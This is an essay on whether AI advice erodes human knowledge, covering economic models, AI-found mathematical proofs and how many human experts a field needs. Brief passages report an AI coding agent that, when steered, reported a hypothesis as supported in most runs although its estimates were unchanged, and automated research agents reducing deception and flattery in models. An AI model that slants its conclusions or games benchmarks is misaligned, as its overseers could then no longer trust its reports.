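Le assumes that people write down what they find out, but they often have little reason to, because most of the benefit goes to others. The formal model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) centres on this problem.

An engineer deciding whether a vessel is safe needs general knowledge, such as how its type of steel cracks, and specific knowledge, such as where the cracks in this vessel are. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, and that the same effort produces both. By studying the vessel, the engineer learns what to do about it and adds slightly to what the field knows about the steel. The engineer does this work for the sake of the vessel and doesn't take the contribution to the field into account because it is so small.

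General knowledge goes out of date as new materials and methods appear, so it lasts only if people keep adding to it. If an AI system gives accurate advice about each vessel but adds nothing to general knowledge, engineers have less reason to study the vessels themselves and therefore contribute less to the field. As general knowledge declines, the findings from studying a vessel become harder to interpret, which makes them less useful, so engineers study even less. Each engineer is still right to use the AI system, because they do better with its advice than without it.

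Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it brings less benefit, which economists call the elasticity of effort. Halving the benefit halves effort if the elasticity is 1, but cuts it to a sixteenth if the elasticity is 4.

In this formal model, general knowledge is the precision of the field's best estimate. When knowledge is scarce, it recovers from a further drop if the elasticity of effort with respect to its return is below 4, and keeps falling if the elasticity is above 4. Suppose people are doing just enough to maintain scarce knowledge, and it then drops to a quarter of its level. The return on effort halves, while the effort needed to maintain what is left falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort to an eighth, which is twice what is needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to a thirty-second,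 which is half of what is needed, so knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate advice lowers general knowledge but does not eliminate it. Above 4, a field can settle at a high level of knowledge or fall to none, depending on where it starts. The table shows solutions to the equations for an elasticity of 5. The other inputs are made up: 10,000 people pool what they learn, general knowledge drifts with a variance of 0.1 per generation, and every other constant is 1. An advice strength of 0.5 means that the AI's advice carries half as much information as a person has about the case before making any effort.

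| Strength of AI advice | Specific question right | General question right, in the long run | Both right | Tipping point for general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 94% | 69% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 76% | 59% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 0% | 0% | always declines |

Weak advice brings a small gain. Advice twice as strong improves specific answers but erodes general knowledge so much that people end up worse off than without AI. It also makes the field more fragile, because a shock that pushed general accuracy below 33 per cent would now start a decline to zero. At a strength of 0.6, no level of general knowledge prompts people to make enough effort to maintain it, so it vanishes.

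Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, given a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case. As advice becomes more accurate, long-run welfare can rise at first but falls beyond some point, even when the elasticity is below 4. Letting more people pool what they learn always raises welfare. However, the accuracy that a field can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people pooling, so a much larger community is only a little safer.

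### People who would contribute anyway

In these equations, everyone is alike, lives for one period and responds to the same incentive. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities have older members whose main work is maintaining the group's knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped feed and raise children after they had stopped having their own. Senior engineers who write standards and train juniors don't do so to get advice about one vessel, so better AI advice would not necessarily stop them.

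Even a small contribution of this kind makes a large difference. In the bottom row of the table, a few experts go on adding general knowledge whatever the AI system does, at less than 1 per cent of the rate at which the whole population added it before AI. General accuracy then settles at 73 per cent instead of zero, compared with 98 per cent without AI. People get both questions right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent without AI. So Robbins gives a good reason to doubt total collapse, but not to doubt decline. Experts also start as novices, so if automation leaves the next generation with weaker teachers, as in Ide's formal model, the group that keeps contributing may not replace itself.

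Even when AI can advise them, many people still have reasons to learn. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point to licences, legal liability, reputation and curiosity. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that required years of medical training set a minimum level of effort. An elasticity above 4 means that a 10 per cent fall in the return on effort would cut effort by more than a third. Such a strong response seems unlikely among licensed engineers who must sign safety reports, but more plausible for unpaid contributions, such as the answers programmers used to post on Stack Overflow.

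Licensing requirements can make engineers learn enough to pass an examination, but they rarely make anyone publish an account of an unusual crack. A profession could stay competent at its daily work while it stopped producing new general knowledge.

### AI that adds general knowledge

The easiest assumption to attack is that AI contributes no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of proteins, adding to biologists' shared knowledge. They also argue that AI can increase the general knowledge that people produce as a by-product of their work, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. A person might then contribute more general knowledge while working less.

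Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of their model, where AI generates new knowledge at a constant rate, as it can in games, algorithm design and mathematics, where a program can check the results. Even a small flow then keeps general knowledge from falling to zero. More accurate AI advice still lowers general knowledge and faster AI discovery raises it, so the net effect depends on which grows faster. To keep general accuracy at 98 per cent in the bottom row of the table, AI would have to supply new knowledge at about 93 per cent of the rate that people once did.

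The assumption that advice is useless to someone who lacks general knowledge is also doubtful. If an AI system correctly recommends scrapping a vessel, the owner benefits even without understanding the reason. For decisions like this, whether the AI system has the general knowledge matters more than whether people do. The assumption is more plausible when someone has to interpret the advice, adapt it or notice that it is wrong.

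### Should regulators limit accuracy?

Because very accurate AI advice can do harm in this model, Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting its accuracy. A regulator would first suspend AI advice so that people went back to learning and general knowledge recovered. It would then allow the advice again, but reduce its accuracy if it exceeded the level that maximises long-run welfare. This works only if general knowledge has not already fallen so low that it would keep declining even without AI.

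Kallel and El Louadi consider the legal limit on accuracy politically unworkable. No company wants to make its product worse, and companies in countries without the limit would gain an advantage. The limit would also be hard to define because accuracy has many aspects. They think rules for single professions are more realistic, since some professions already restrict how advisers may give advice.

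In safety work, a more basic objection is that a deliberately blurred inspection tool would miss cracks that a better one would have found, and people could be hurt. That harm is hard to justify by an elasticity that nobody has measured. Inspectors could instead read each trace before seeing the tool's advice, like the apprentices, which would preserve some of their effort without making the advice worse. Acemoglu and colleagues' other recommendation, better sharing of what people learn, does not require a less accurate tool.

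### Can a field go back?

In Le's formal model, if the AI becomes less accurate, more people find things out for themselves, and its accuracy recovers. But this works only if people can still learn as easily as before. Two formal models from late 2026 drop that assumption by giving each person a skill that grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either alone or with AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. A population of full experts, whose work alone is assigned a value of 1, switches to AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than that. If people reconsider their choice weekly and skills take about five weeks to adjust, a population that has lost its skills returns to working alone only when the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.32. Between 0.32 and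 1, the population keeps working the way it already does. Anyone who goes back to working alone starts with almost no skill, and their work is worth little for a while, so few others follow.

Relearning speed matters more here than forgetting speed. If people relearn twice as fast, they return to unaided work at a threshold of 0.49 instead of 0.32. Faster forgetting doesn't change that threshold, but it lets a temporary advantage become permanent more easily. Lambiotte simulated a period of cheap AI by raising the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 and then restoring it. On the weekly timescale, every simulated population went back to unaided work if the period lasted 15 weeks, and none did if it lasted 17.

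A population's average skill is not enough to predict whether it will recover. In one set of simulations, skill held by people who still worked without AI contributed about three times as much to recovery as the same amount of skill held by AI users. A field may therefore be more likely to recover if some of its experts keep working without AI than if everyone retains a little skill.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions but adds a penalty that grows as more people use AI, because their work becomes alike and less original. If this penalty is high enough, people stop adopting AI before everyone depends on it. Making AI output more varied can therefore make dependence harder to reverse. In the paper's example, AI's basic benefit had to fall to 0.79 before people went back to working alone, or to 0.65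 when output was more varied. When people seldom switch between working alone and using AI, a field is less likely to become locked into AI, but it splits into highly skilled people and dependent ones.

Both formal models probably overstate how easily people can recover lost skills where tacit knowledge matters, as it did for the TEA laser. They assume that anyone who works without AI can regain full skill alone, at a fixed speed. If nobody is left to learn from, relearning could take decades or never happen, however useful AI is.

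### One AI system or many?

So far, each formal model has had a single AI system or many identical ones. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask whether that is a good arrangement. Everyone in their model starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, and the best possible answer is the plain average of these estimates. People then repeatedly revise their estimates towards those of the people they listen to. They eventually agree, but groups whose members mostly listen to one another can have too much influence on the answer they reach.

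An AI system that averages everyone's beliefs and reports the result could correct this imbalance, but its developer has to decide how much weight to give each group without knowing exactly who listens to whom. If the system updates slowly, some range of weights improves the final answer across many plausible networks. If it updates too fast, no such range exists, because the beliefs it trains on already contain its own recent answers and it counts the same information repeatedly.

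Several local AI systems, each trained mainly on the people who know about one topic, improve the group's answers whatever the network looks like, because a mistake about one topic does not spread to the others. Replacing them with one global system makes answers worse on at least one topic, though it may improve them on others. This suggests that pressure-vessel engineers would benefit from a system trained on their own records, even if a general assistant were better on average.

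The advice to update slowly is less convincing. In this formal model, people receive all their information at the start and the truth never changes, so a slow system misses nothing. In Le's formal model, facts do change, and an AI model released half as often has twice as long to go out of date. With a cost of 0.3, halving the release rate would raise the fresh share needed from 12 to 25 per cent. Slow updating therefore suits settled subjects better than fields whose methods are changing.

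### What researchers would have to measure

To calibrate these formal models to a profession, researchers would need to know how hard it is to find things out, how fast facts change, and how much people cut their effort when AI gives good advice. Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the drop in effort by studying organisations that introduce AI at different times. Such studies would need to measure what people contribute to shared knowledge, such as documentation and public explanations, because faster work on private tasks doesn't show whether those contributions have changed.

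The main difficulty is that people may have moved their contributions elsewhere rather than stopped contributing. Some of the programmers who left Stack Overflow may now explain things to colleagues in private chats or on internal company pages, in which case the profession still has that knowledge. Researchers would need access to private records as well as public sites to tell whether contributions had moved or stopped.

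Kallel and El Louadi also propose watching whether AI advice gets worse in fields that depend on it heavily. This would be a good test of Le's formal model, in which accuracy depends on what people write, but a poor test of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, which holds the accuracy of the advice fixed while people's general knowledge declines.

Frigerio and colleagues identify two quantities to compare when studying lock-in: how long a skill lasts without practice, and how long people stay with or without AI before switching. Earlier research suggests that unpractised cognitive skills lose half their strength within weeks or months. An inspection firm could measure both quantities by logging when its inspectors use AI and occasionally giving them traces to read without it. The firm could also count how many unusual cracks they write up for others before and after it introduces AI.

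## Can AI replace the experts who add and check knowledge?

The strongest argument against degradation is that if AI can both find and test new knowledge, a field's knowledge could keep growing while its human experts die out. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI models solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs. Most formal models of asking AI instead of learning assume that AI can pass on only what people have found out, which was a fair description of the language models of 2023.

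### Three discoveries

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than n, so that for any δ above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+δ). In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements that have n^(1+δ) such pairs for one fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof emerged while staff were evaluating the model.

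People checked the proof. OpenAI sent it privately to outside mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. One of the nine, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps, rules that use polynomial formulas to move every point of a space somewhere else. Some maps never fold or flatten the space anywhere, so points that start close enough together always end up apart. The conjecture was that under such a map distant points can't end up in the same place either. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026 and announced it casually on X, as described in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian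 conjecture is false thanx’*. With u standing for 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A longer calculation confirms that the map never folds or flattens anything. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that tests formal proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Checks in a similar system, Lean, appeared on the day of the announcement. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

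Checking the map does not explain why it works. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, while a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, rewrote the example so that most of this no longer looks like luck. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and one quadratic. The map, in disguised form, multiplies the two pieces back together, and the three points above are three ways of splitting the same cubic. A small change to one splitting can't turn it into another, which is why nearby points stay apart.

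One step still seemed miraculous to Tao, who had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and found simple properties that explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them.

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial in yes-or-no variables has degree d, stays between 0 and 1 and varies by a reasonable amount, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. "Substantial" means at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d. If they are right, then on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

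In early November 2026, a startup named Physical Superintelligence announced a proof with a power of about 6, which it had found by running its own research software on an internal Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, had not yet understood the proof but accepted it because the Lean program had checked every step and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford had already written a readable account.

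In all three cases, a person or company set the AI to work on a question that people had asked. But the answers were not in any training text, so an AI model can sometimes produce knowledge that its sources don't contain.

### From expert readers to certificates

During 2026, OpenAI quickly came to rely less on experts to check its models' proofs. In February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its model's research proofs were hard to verify without expert review. In May, it still relied on mathematicians to read the unit distance proof. By August, it was attaching Lean certificates, which a computer can check, to new results. In October, it released 372 more results, many with Lean versions. Most of the 372 came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing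 AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, that Alpöge found with Claude and posted on 20 November. The proof consisted of four pages and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish the archive, but Lean can check it without a human reading it.

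AI greatly improves the outlook for knowledge that people can state and prove. Training on verified proofs can teach a new AI model to prove things its predecessor rarely could, so models don't have to get worse with each generation. Losing a proof also matters less. Mathematicians took decades to return to invariant theory, but an AI model might now reprove a forgotten theorem in an afternoon, provided someone still knows to ask for it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also expect AI to help with a "big cleanup" of the literature, in which mathematicians would repair errors, fill gaps and find results that different people had published under different names. Fields can lose knowledge when readers can't tell sound records from faulty ones, and the cleanup would help with that.

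Etingof and Gerovitch note that published successes alone do not show how many attempts failed. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI admitted that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the Millennium Prize Problems (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). These are seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, with a million-dollar prize for each. But in September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven.

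### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from a formal statement and its definitions, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose an engineer defines a vessel's safety margin as its strength minus its load, and asks for a proof that the margin is never negative. If the engineer enters both quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the proof checker Lean evaluates 5 − 8 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. Lean would then accept a valid proof of the claim even for a vessel whose load exceeds its strength.

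Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition behind it, with the intended claim. Ramos and colleagues did some of this for the Jacobian counterexample by proving that the entries of their formal Jacobian were correct. For a famous conjecture, the comparison takes much less work than reading the proof, and thousands of people know what the statement should be. A mistake in formalizing a specialist's claim is more likely to go unnoticed if only four people can read the claim. AI models can also make the comparison, but if one model writes the formal statement, the definitions and the plain-language summary, all three could contain the same misunderstanding.

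A certificate also doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a computer that applies the rules of deduction to the axioms one after another, without regard to meaning. It would produce theorems forever, and nearly all of them would be useless to people. *Math after AI* (2026) explains that mathematicians prized open problems partly because a solution was the easiest evidence that someone had done something both new and interesting. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams rejects the idea that mathematicians simply pull a conjecture out of a box and try to prove it.

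Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that choosing what to value will become a central part of a mathematician's job. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but in Braverman's view it can't decide what matters to people, however capable it becomes. That seems right, although it is a point about whose values count, not about ability. An AI model might still learn to predict very well which questions mathematicians will find fruitful. A field could then keep producing good results for a long time with little human guidance, at least by the standards mathematicians held when they trained the model.

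### Fields without a proof checker

Few fields can test their claims as easily and conclusively as mathematics can. The table lists ways to test a claim, roughly from easiest to hardest to automate, with examples from the pressure-vessel specialty.

| How people test a claim | Example | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stress formula follows from the equations of elasticity | A statement that does not say what people meant |
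| Running code | A stress program gives the right answer for 500 known cases | Cases that nobody thought to include |
| Cheap experiment | A new polish leaves cracks visible on scrap steel | Differences between the scrap and real vessels |
| Slow or costly experiment | A new alloy holds its load at 450 °C for ten years | Rare failures, because few specimens fit the budget |
| Expert judgement | One research proposal is more promising than another | Mistakes that the experts share |

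AI can already do research on its own where a test is easy to run and gives a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained models with them, and used public benchmarks to check whether the bad behaviour had become rarer. Their best methods significantly reduced it and largely preserved the models' other abilities.

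Anthropic, where the project took place, writes in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that measuring the success of such research is enormously challenging, but the agents had the advantage of working on failures that benchmarks could already measure. People had decided which failures mattered and built the tests for them. The agents would probably get better at the wrong thing if a benchmark measured it.

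Another experiment from the same month tested AI models' judgement on a task where they had no score to aim for. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. To make the answers reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and all 92 pairs in the test are ones where they strongly preferred one proposal. An expert would agree with these answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

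With so few pairs, chance alone can shift a score by about ten percentage points either way, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Alpöge had used the same model to find the Jacobian counterexample a month earlier. Evidently a model can help settle a famous mathematical problem without being good at this kind of judgement.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, though, and researchers can be wrong. When a model disagrees with them, the test can't show whose choice would have led to better research. Finding out would mean carrying out both proposals in each pair, which would be slow. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

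Slow experiments limit AI in a different way. An AI model may suggest a hundred alloys in a minute, but directly testing whether a vessel will last ten years at 450 °C still takes ten years. Engineers can test hotter specimens for a shorter time and extrapolate, and AI may help them choose better tests, but the extrapolation relies on an assumption that only the long test can confirm. Somebody also has to notice when a furnace has drifted or a material has changed, as happened when new batches of Fogbank came out too pure. Automated laboratories could take over part of that work, but their designers would have to anticipate the faults and include sensors for them.

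If lost, the warning that a formula fails above 400 °C would therefore be much harder to recover than a theorem. An AI model could reprove the theorem from its axioms, but to rediscover the warning, someone would have to suspect a problem, get the steel and heat it.

### Does a result count if nobody understands it?

The 372 results of October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states that, given a large set of simple equations where some assignment of values satisfies 99 per cent of them, finding an assignment that satisfies even 1 per cent is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. The proof had a Lean certificate, but when Aaronson (2026) wrote about the release the next day in *The Mathocalypse*, it appeared that humans had understood almost none of the proofs.

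The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and the claims that made up one part of the argument were scattered throughout the text. Moshkovitz spent the next few weeks doing little but studying it with other leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October Moshkovitz was giving talks on the proof. Moshkovitz's three-hour public lecture in November covered the central new idea but did not reach one of the main steps. According to Aaronson, experts are now writing more readable versions.

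At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing. If one leading expert needed three weeks to understand each result, the whole set would take that expert about 1,100 weeks, or more than 20 years. The Unique Games proof is probably harder than most, but several experts worked on it at once. According to Panidapu in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Tao distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof, and describes digestion as "subjective and human-paced". AI has sped up generation and verification far more than digestion.

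Mathematicians disagree about whether a proof that nobody has understood adds to mathematics. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) describes colleagues who value the pursuit of truth most. They reason that mathematics can flourish as long as someone or something produces mathematical truth, and that society should give its resources to whoever or whatever does this best. Aougab rejects this view and regards mathematics as a human practice by definition. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and describes theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. Litt makes the milder claim that a machine might produce answers people value, but that those answers would not by themselves help anyone understand them.

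Part of this is a dispute over what "mathematics" means, which no experiment will settle. For cumulative knowledge, what people can do with the result matters more. An engineer can apply a theorem knowing only what it states and that it is true, so a certified theorem adds something useful to the field even if nobody understands its proof. But to adapt the method to a new problem, somebody has to know how the proof works. Moshkovitz found ingredients in the Unique Games proof that are interesting in their own right, including a probability bound that relies on a trick with harmonic numbers. Other people can now try these on other problems, which they could not have done from the certificate alone.

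An AI model might do the adapting instead. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some practical. But he concedes that this gives no reason to keep humans at the centre to anyone who is happy to leave understanding to AI as well. If understanding were left to AI, people would be like inspectors who follow a good manual but can't correct it. They would lose nothing as long as the AI stayed available and reliable, but they would have no good way to notice if it became less reliable.

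An AI model does not automatically retain the discoveries it makes. A couple of days after the Jacobian announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. Using a model does not change its weights, so a discovery is lost when the session ends unless someone writes it down. Later models learn of it only if someone publishes it and a developer trains on the publication, or if those models look it up.

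### Training successors when AI proves the theorems

Ken Ono, a mathematician who left academia for an AI startup, told about 150 students and staff at Berkeley in September that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes their anger and frustration. It also quotes Aaronson, who expects that if he proves another theorem, it won't be because anyone needed a human to prove it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, however, reports that Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics) in July, was "on the more optimistic side" when a high-school reporter asked what to tell anxious students.

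Proving new theorems used to add to knowledge while also training students and showing that they had become experts. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that mathematicians will have to separate skills they had treated as one. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, also sees a consensus emerging that journals should mainly judge the mathematics itself. That makes sense for readers, who want correct and interesting papers. But a published paper then no longer shows that its author can do hard mathematics unaided, and universities have relied on publications to choose the people who will teach the next generation.

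Litt fears that human understanding of mathematics, and perhaps mathematical progress too, could stall if universities don't adapt. A student who has to publish to get a job can get a respectable result from AI for a few dollars, while learning the subject takes years. Litt also warns against training people mainly in whatever AI still does badly, such as building theories or asking good questions, because universities change more slowly than AI models improve. Litt thinks producing good mathematicians should be a goal in its own right, alongside producing and understanding good mathematics.

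Etingof and Gerovitch make the most detailed proposals. A doctoral thesis would no longer need to prove anything new, and its originality could lie in its questions, its methods or the connections it makes. Students would still practise on problems that others have already solved. Oral examinations would supplement written ones, and departments would judge job candidates through long mathematical conversations instead of by counting their theorems. For research training, they suggest small groups in which students first discuss a problem with a member of staff and take notes. The staff member then asks an AI model to respond to the notes, and the students divide up the response and check it. Like a tutor that gives hints before answers, this order makes students think before they see the AI's response.

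They compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town pays for even when nothing is burning. They argue that nobody can predict which expertise society will need, and that expertise takes years to acquire and is lost without constant exercise. The comparison works for training, since firefighters practise on fires they have lit themselves and students can practise on theorems that AI has already proved. It is weaker for funding, because a town would find out at the next fire that its fire department had lost its skills, but a society might not find out that its mathematicians could no longer judge AI's work if AI systems reported that the work was sound.

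## How many human experts does a field need?

Nobody has published a validated minimum number of experts for any field. The best alternative is to list what experts have to do and estimate how many people each job takes. Between them, a field's experts must cover all of its sub-skills, train successors, check the work that AI produces and practice enough to stay skilled. The minimum is the largest number that any one of these jobs requires, or more if the same people don't have time for all of them.

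One example is the pressure-vessel specialty, which has 300 experts and 200 sub-skills. The inputs below are made up, so the results show which factors affect how many experts a field needs, but they are not estimates of that number.

### Holding every sub-skill

Suppose each expert masters one sub-skill, chosen at random. The first experts nearly all learn sub-skills that nobody else has, but later ones mostly duplicate what somebody already knows. With K sub-skills, it takes about K ln K experts to leave only about one sub-skill uncovered on average. For 200 sub-skills, that is about 1,060 experts, while a field that assigned each expert a different sub-skill would need only 200.

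Broader training greatly reduces the number of experts needed. If each expert holds a random 40 of the 200 sub-skills, the chance that any one expert lacks a given sub-skill is 0.8, so a group of n experts lacks 200 × 0.8ⁿ sub-skills on average. With 24 experts, that is about one missing sub-skill, and with 45 there is a 99 per cent chance that none is missing.

Real learners crowd into the sub-skills that employers ask for rather than choosing at random, and a few sub-skills attract hardly anyone. If only 1 expert in 60 learns to polish a specimen without hiding the cracks, a field of 100 experts has a 19 per cent chance of including nobody who can do it. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes 274 experts. With planning, a field of 15 experts with 40 sub-skills each could have three experts in every sub-skill.

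### Training successors

A sub-skill also has to outlast the people who hold it. The replacement number, R, is the average number of successors each expert trains to full competence. Some experts train several and others none. The simplest assumption is that these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events. Under that assumption, a third of experts train nobody when R is 1.1.

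An expert's line of successors dies out only if every successor's line does. The probability q that a line dies out therefore satisfies q = e^(R(q − 1)), which gives about 0.82 for an R of 1.1. If the lines are independent, the lines of all n experts die out with probability qⁿ.

| Experts at the start | R = 1.1 | R = 1.25 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 14% | 1% | 0.02% |
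| 25 | 0.8% | 0.001% | practically zero |

Ten experts who train an average of 1.25 successors each are about as safe as 25 who train 1.1. If R, the average number of successors per expert, is 1 or less, the expertise eventually dies out. That would take a very long time for all 300 experts, but a sub-skill with five holders and an R of exactly 1 has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing within three generations and a 42 per cent chance within ten.

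An R above 1 can't last forever either, because a field has a limited number of jobs. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) models a population of fixed size. When someone dies, a newcomer who knows nothing takes their place, and each person occasionally learns everything another randomly chosen person knows. The stock of knowledge grows steadily but collapses almost to nothing at random times. By the paper's equations, a group of ten whose members each learn from someone twice in an average lifetime would lose everything it started with after about 14 lifetimes on average, and a group of 20 after about 69. The losses are this large partly because learners acquire everything a teacher knows, so the same people end up holding all of it.

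These calculations treat each person's luck as independent. If all five people with a sub-skill work for one firm and it closes its laboratory, the field could lose them all at once.

There is some evidence on how AI affects the supply of successors in science. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, of which about 311,000 used AI. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists (those who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 in other teams. But juniors who worked with AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, and did so about 1.4 years sooner. R depends on both how many juniors enter the field and how many of them succeed, so smaller teams alone don't show that R has fallen. Most of the AI papers also used older kinds of machine learning,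 not today's language models.

### Checking what AI produces

The number of experts needed for checking is a matter of hours:

experts = AI outputs per year × share audited × hours per audit ÷ hours each expert can spare per year

Suppose AI writes 200,000 vessel assessments a year, experts audit 5 per cent of them, each audit takes three hours, and each expert can spend 1,000 hours a year on audits. The field then needs 30 auditors. If AI's output grows tenfold and experts still audit 5 per cent, the field needs 300.

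Auditing a fixed share of assessments is wasteful, however. If 300 randomly chosen assessments contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, whether AI wrote 20,000 assessments or two million. This applies only to the kinds of case the auditors sampled, so they can't learn how AI handles an unusual alloy by checking thousands of routine ultrasound traces. If each of the 200 sub-skills needs its own 300 audits a year, the total is 60,000 audits, or 180 experts. To show that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000, the field would need ten times as many audits and 1,800 experts, six times as many as it has. It could meet that standard only if automated tests did most of the checking.

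The hours per audit depend on what an auditor has to read. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. When the researchers instructed one agent, Claude Code, to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs reporting that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, but its statistical estimates hardly changed. An auditor who only recalculated the estimates would have passed the reports, because the fault was in how the agent drew its conclusion from them.

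### Staying in practice

The need for practice usually limits how many experts a field can keep, and doesn't add to the number it needs. If a type of crack turns up 60 times a year and an inspector must assess ten a year to stay good at it, the field can keep six inspectors in practice. If AI takes over 90 per cent of those cases, the six cases left each year are too few for even one inspector, though the field might need 25 inspectors to pass the skill on.

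Audits can close much of this gap if the auditors assess each case themselves before they see AI's answer. Three hundred audits a year would keep 30 people in practice. But for a rare type of crack there may be only 60 cases. Even if the auditors checked them all and found no errors, they could conclude only that AI's underlying error rate was probably below 5 per cent. The field would have to make up the shortfall in cases with scrapped vessels or cases from the archive.

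Here are the requirements for the specialty, assuming 40 sub-skills per expert and an R of 1.1.

| Requirement | What it assumes | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, planned training | Three holders for every sub-skill | 15 |
| Coverage, unplanned training | A 99% chance that somebody has a sub-skill that 1 in 60 learn | 274 |
| Succession, planned training | 25 holders for every sub-skill | 125 |
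| Succession, unplanned training | 25 holders for a sub-skill that 1 in 60 learn | 1,500 |
| Checking | 300 audits a year for every sub-skill | 180 |

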